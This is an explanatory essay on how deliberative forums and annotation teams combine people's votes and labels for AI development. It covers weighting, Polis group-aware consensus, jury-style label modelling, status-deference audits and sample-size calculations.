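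The effect of secrecy also depends on the voter's competence. In *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, Mattozzi and Nakaguma studied committees whose members care about their careers. Public voting curbed the biases of competent members and secret voting curbed those of incompetent ones, so public voting led to better decisions only when biases were large. For an annotation team, this is some reason to have senior adjudicators sign their rulings. Junior annotators could still label in private, since pressure from above is more likely to be their problem.

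### What weighting corrects

When organisers weight answers to match the population, as in the results of Meta's 2023 forum, each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose graduates are 70 per cent of a panel but 40 per cent of the public. Each graduate then has a weight of 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57, and each non-graduate has a weight of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.

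Suppose 40 per cent of graduates support a rule before and after a discussion. Support among non-graduates falls from 70 per cent to 50, only because they defer to the graduates.

| | Support before the discussion | Support after the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 49% | 43% |
| Weighted | 58% | 46% |

Weighting the final ballots raises support for the rule from 43 to 46 per cent, still far below the 58 per cent that the public would have given without the deference. Weighting changes how much each ballot counts, but it can't undo the influence that some members had on how others voted. Deference lowers support by 12 points in the weighted figures instead of 6, because the people who deferred now count for more.

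Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. With these weights, 100 people give about as precise an estimate as 70 people would without weights, by the usual formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). Organisers can weight only by characteristics they have recorded. Huang and colleagues could not include race when they selected the sample for Collective Constitutional AI, because the survey company's demographic tools did not cover it.

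### Agreement across opinion groups

When people vote on a list of statements, the simplest rule is to keep the most popular ones. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that this can shut out a very large minority. If 51 per cent of participants agree with one set of statements and 49 per cent with another, only the first set makes the list. The paper's remedy is "justified representation", a requirement from the theory of electing committees. Whenever a tenth of the participants all support the same statement, a list of ten must include something that at least one of them supports.

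Polis, the platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, offers a different remedy, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis*. The software sorts participants into clusters that vote alike, estimates how likely each cluster is to agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates:

P(cluster) = (1 + agree votes in the cluster) / (2 + all votes in the cluster)

group-aware consensus = P(cluster 1) × P(cluster 2) × …

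The added 1 and 2 smooth the rates, so that a single early vote can't produce an estimate of 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose there are two clusters, of 80 and 20 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agreement among the 80 | Agreement among the 20 | Overall agreement | Product of the plain rates | Product with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
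| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.47 |

A wins on overall agreement, but B wins easily on group-aware consensus. Group-aware consensus gives each member of the small cluster more influence than a member of the large one. One extra "agree" from the small cluster raises B's plain product by 0.035, about four times as much as one from the large cluster. Like a unanimity rule, it protects whoever is outnumbered, whether they are bus drivers or surgeons.

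The score also depends on how many clusters there are. Huang and colleagues had two, and in effect kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which means about 85 per cent agreement in each cluster if both agree equally. With five clusters, a statement with 85 per cent agreement in every one would score only 0.44.

The number of clusters Polis reports depends partly on the order in which votes arrived, because the software starts each calculation from the result of the last. It chooses a number from two to five. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, acknowledges in its guide *Opinion Groups* that there is no one right way to find clusters. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations, about three quarters of which reported two clusters. Recalculating from the final votes alone gave the same number in only 70 of the 112 conversations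 where this was possible. The new number isn't necessarily better, but an organiser who relies on group-aware consensus should check whether the same statements would be chosen under a different clustering.

People also have to see a statement before anyone can measure its support. Gelauff shows that Polis's usual formula for choosing what to display strongly favours agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with, other things being equal. If the first few voters pass on a statement, few others may ever see it. An unfamiliar point, such as the carer's about people who ask on behalf of a relative, might therefore disappear before other carers arrive to support it. A bug removed the weighting towards agreement between March 2025 and July 2026.

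### A minority that the clusters miss

Polis builds its clusters from votes, so it protects a group only if its members vote alike across many statements, and members of a low-status group may not. Suppose the 20 people who mostly reject statement A are carers. They dislike A for the same reason but disagree with each other about everything else, so the software spreads them evenly over both clusters instead of giving them their own. Agreement with A is then about 76 per cent in each cluster, and A's score is 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.58. A now beats B, although nobody has changed a vote.

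In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) notes that clustering can disadvantage people whose views are far from the centre of their cluster, and that there has been very little research on which algorithms deliberation platforms should use. One exception is a 2024 randomised trial, cited by Gelauff, in which participants felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by the one from Polis, though feeling represented is weaker evidence of representation than a result that follows one's votes.

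An organiser who knows which groups need protection can define them in advance. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) divides participants by demographics and ranks statements by their lowest level of agreement in any segment. With carers as a segment, A scores 20 per cent however carers vote on other matters. The paper also gives a more general formula, with settings that range from overall agreement to this lowest-segment rule, so an organiser can choose how much power to give the least satisfied group.

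One difficulty with this approach is that someone has to decide which segments matter and ask people which they belong to. Another is that small segments produce erratic results. If the true agreement rate were 70 per cent in each of ten 11-person segments, the lowest measured rate would typically be around 50 per cent by chance.

Deference is a worse problem because it makes a statement look like common ground. If the carers discuss A with a surgeon and half of those who rejected it give way, their agreement rises from 20 to 60 per cent, and A appears to bridge the two groups. It is therefore safest to measure agreement across groups using votes cast before any discussion in which members could recognise each other's status.

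### Keeping annotators' disagreements

Annotation teams face the same choices when they combine labels. Fleisig and colleagues note that majority voting always discards the labels of outnumbered annotators, and they cite a 2021 finding that combined labels agree disproportionately with white annotators' labels. Developers can instead keep every label, or train a model to predict how each annotator would label new items. They can also use those predictions to simulate a "jury", deciding how many seats each group gets and combining the jurors' predicted labels into a verdict.

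Suppose 100 annotators judge whether a joke about a disability is harmful. Of the 20 who have the disability, 80 per cent call it harmful, as do 30 per cent of the other 80. The last column shows the result if the annotators first discuss the joke and half of the disabled annotators who think it harmful give way and say it is not.

| Method | With labels from before the discussion | With labels from after the discussion |
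|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless (40% say harmful) | Harmless (32% say harmful) |
| Keeping each label | A visible split, 80% against 30% | Almost no split, 40% against 30% |
| Modelling each annotator | Predicts that most disabled annotators would object to such jokes | Predicts that most would not |
| A jury with half its seats for disabled annotators | Harmful (55% of expected votes) | Harmless (35% of expected votes) |

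When annotators label independently, the jury gives disabled annotators a say that the majority vote denied them. But if those annotators deferred to others before their labels were recorded, half of the jury's votes would partly reflect other people's opinions. The same would happen with the juniors in the earlier three-annotator example, since a model trained on their final labels would reproduce their deference to the senior. A team can avoid this by saving each person's first label and training on that, or on both labels with a note of which came first.

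Fleisig and colleagues cite work in which modelling individual annotators improved performance on tasks such as answering questions, and other work in which using disagreement among annotators made models' confidence more accurate. But most papers in this line of research still test their models against majority labels, so a model that reproduced a minority's opinions perfectly could score badly.

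Group labels are also only a rough guide to opinion. In one study of hate speech that Fleisig and colleagues describe, race helped to predict how annotators would disagree, but gender and education did not. People's use of social media and whether they considered toxic content a problem helped a great deal. Balancing a jury by gender might therefore change its decisions little compared with balancing it by experience of online abuse. Whoever decides which groups get seats is judging whose views should count, and the developer makes that judgement unless it delegates the choice.

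Keeping all the labels lets people outside the team see which ones a decision overrode, but the team still has to decide, since a chatbot can usually give only one reply. Teams should also limit how many items one person labels, or give the busiest annotators less weight, because otherwise a few people's opinions may make up most of a dataset with hundreds of contributors.

### A practical audit

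An organiser can check for status effects without knowing why any particular person changed their mind. The main requirement is to collect the right records from the start:

1. Before the event, decide which status characteristics to examine, such as gender, education, occupation and experience with AI. Choosing them afterwards makes it easy to find a pattern that is only chance.
2. Collect private ballots before the briefing, after the briefing and after the discussion. The middle ballot separates what people took from the briefing from what happened in the group.
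3. Log each member's airtime and number of turns, and note whether anyone replied to their points.
4. Calculate the domination index for every group and issue, once for each status characteristic.
5. Publish the results for each status group, including those that show no effect, with margins of error.

The fourth step is worth doing even when everybody seems to agree, because low disagreement is poor evidence of equal influence. *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks* (2025) describes a network in which opinions were only mildly polarised but one group dominated the consensus.

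Publishing results by group can expose individuals. If a group of six includes one surgeon, a separate result for surgeons reveals that person's vote, so organisers should combine figures across groups and withhold those for very small categories. Organisers may also worry that showing people how they differed from the others will make the losers resentful. But in an experiment with 181 people reported in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), those who could explore other participants' experiences and predicted support for a policy considered the decision more legitimate, even though it went against their own preference. Organisers still need the audit even when participants consider the decision legitimate.

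### How many groups are enough?

If status makes no difference, about half the groups should move towards their advantaged members, provided nothing else pushes them that way. Suppose the true rate is 55 per cent, close to what the earlier calculation gave for advantaged members with double influence. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an organiser needs n independent groups:

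n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 783

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 sets the chance of detection. Larger effects need far fewer groups:

| True rate of movement towards the advantaged | Groups needed | People needed, at ten per group |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 7,830 |
| 60% | 194 | 1,940 |
| 70% | 47 | 470 |

Meta's 2023 forum had 1,545 participants, or about 155 groups of ten. With that many groups, a test on a single proposal could reliably detect only rates of about 61 per cent or more. A company's finding of "no significant domination" in twenty groups is therefore very weak evidence that domination was absent.

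Counting every issue separately overstates the sample size, because the same confident surgeon may sway a group on all of them. With 38 proposals, 155 groups give 5,890 results, which would be more than enough if they were independent. If any two results from one group have a correlation of 0.1, the 5,890 results are equivalent to 5,890 / (1 + 37 × 0.1) ≈ 1,250 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 490, which is too few to tell 55 per cent from 50.

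Groups that discuss the same issue aren't fully independent either, since they share a briefing and usually the same experts. Luskin and colleagues allowed for this dependence. Judging by their margins of error, their 2,601 pairs provided about as much information as 600 to 2,100 independent ones. The real figure could be lower, because they warn that one group may also behave similarly across issues, and their calculation doesn't separately allow for this.

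Organisers can get more accurate margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole groups from their data and recalculating the result each time. Gelauff does this with whole Polis conversations. This method accounts for similarity within groups but not for the effect of an expert shared across groups. To account for that, organisers need data on many issues, preferably from several events. Few developers will convene 783 groups on their own, so they would learn more by recording the same measures in the same format and pooling their data.

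Annotation projects have many items but few groups of annotators. If a senior annotator and two juniors label 10,000 answers together, their records can show quite precisely whether the juniors follow the senior. But the records provide almost no evidence about whether juniors follow seniors in other teams, because they cover only one team.
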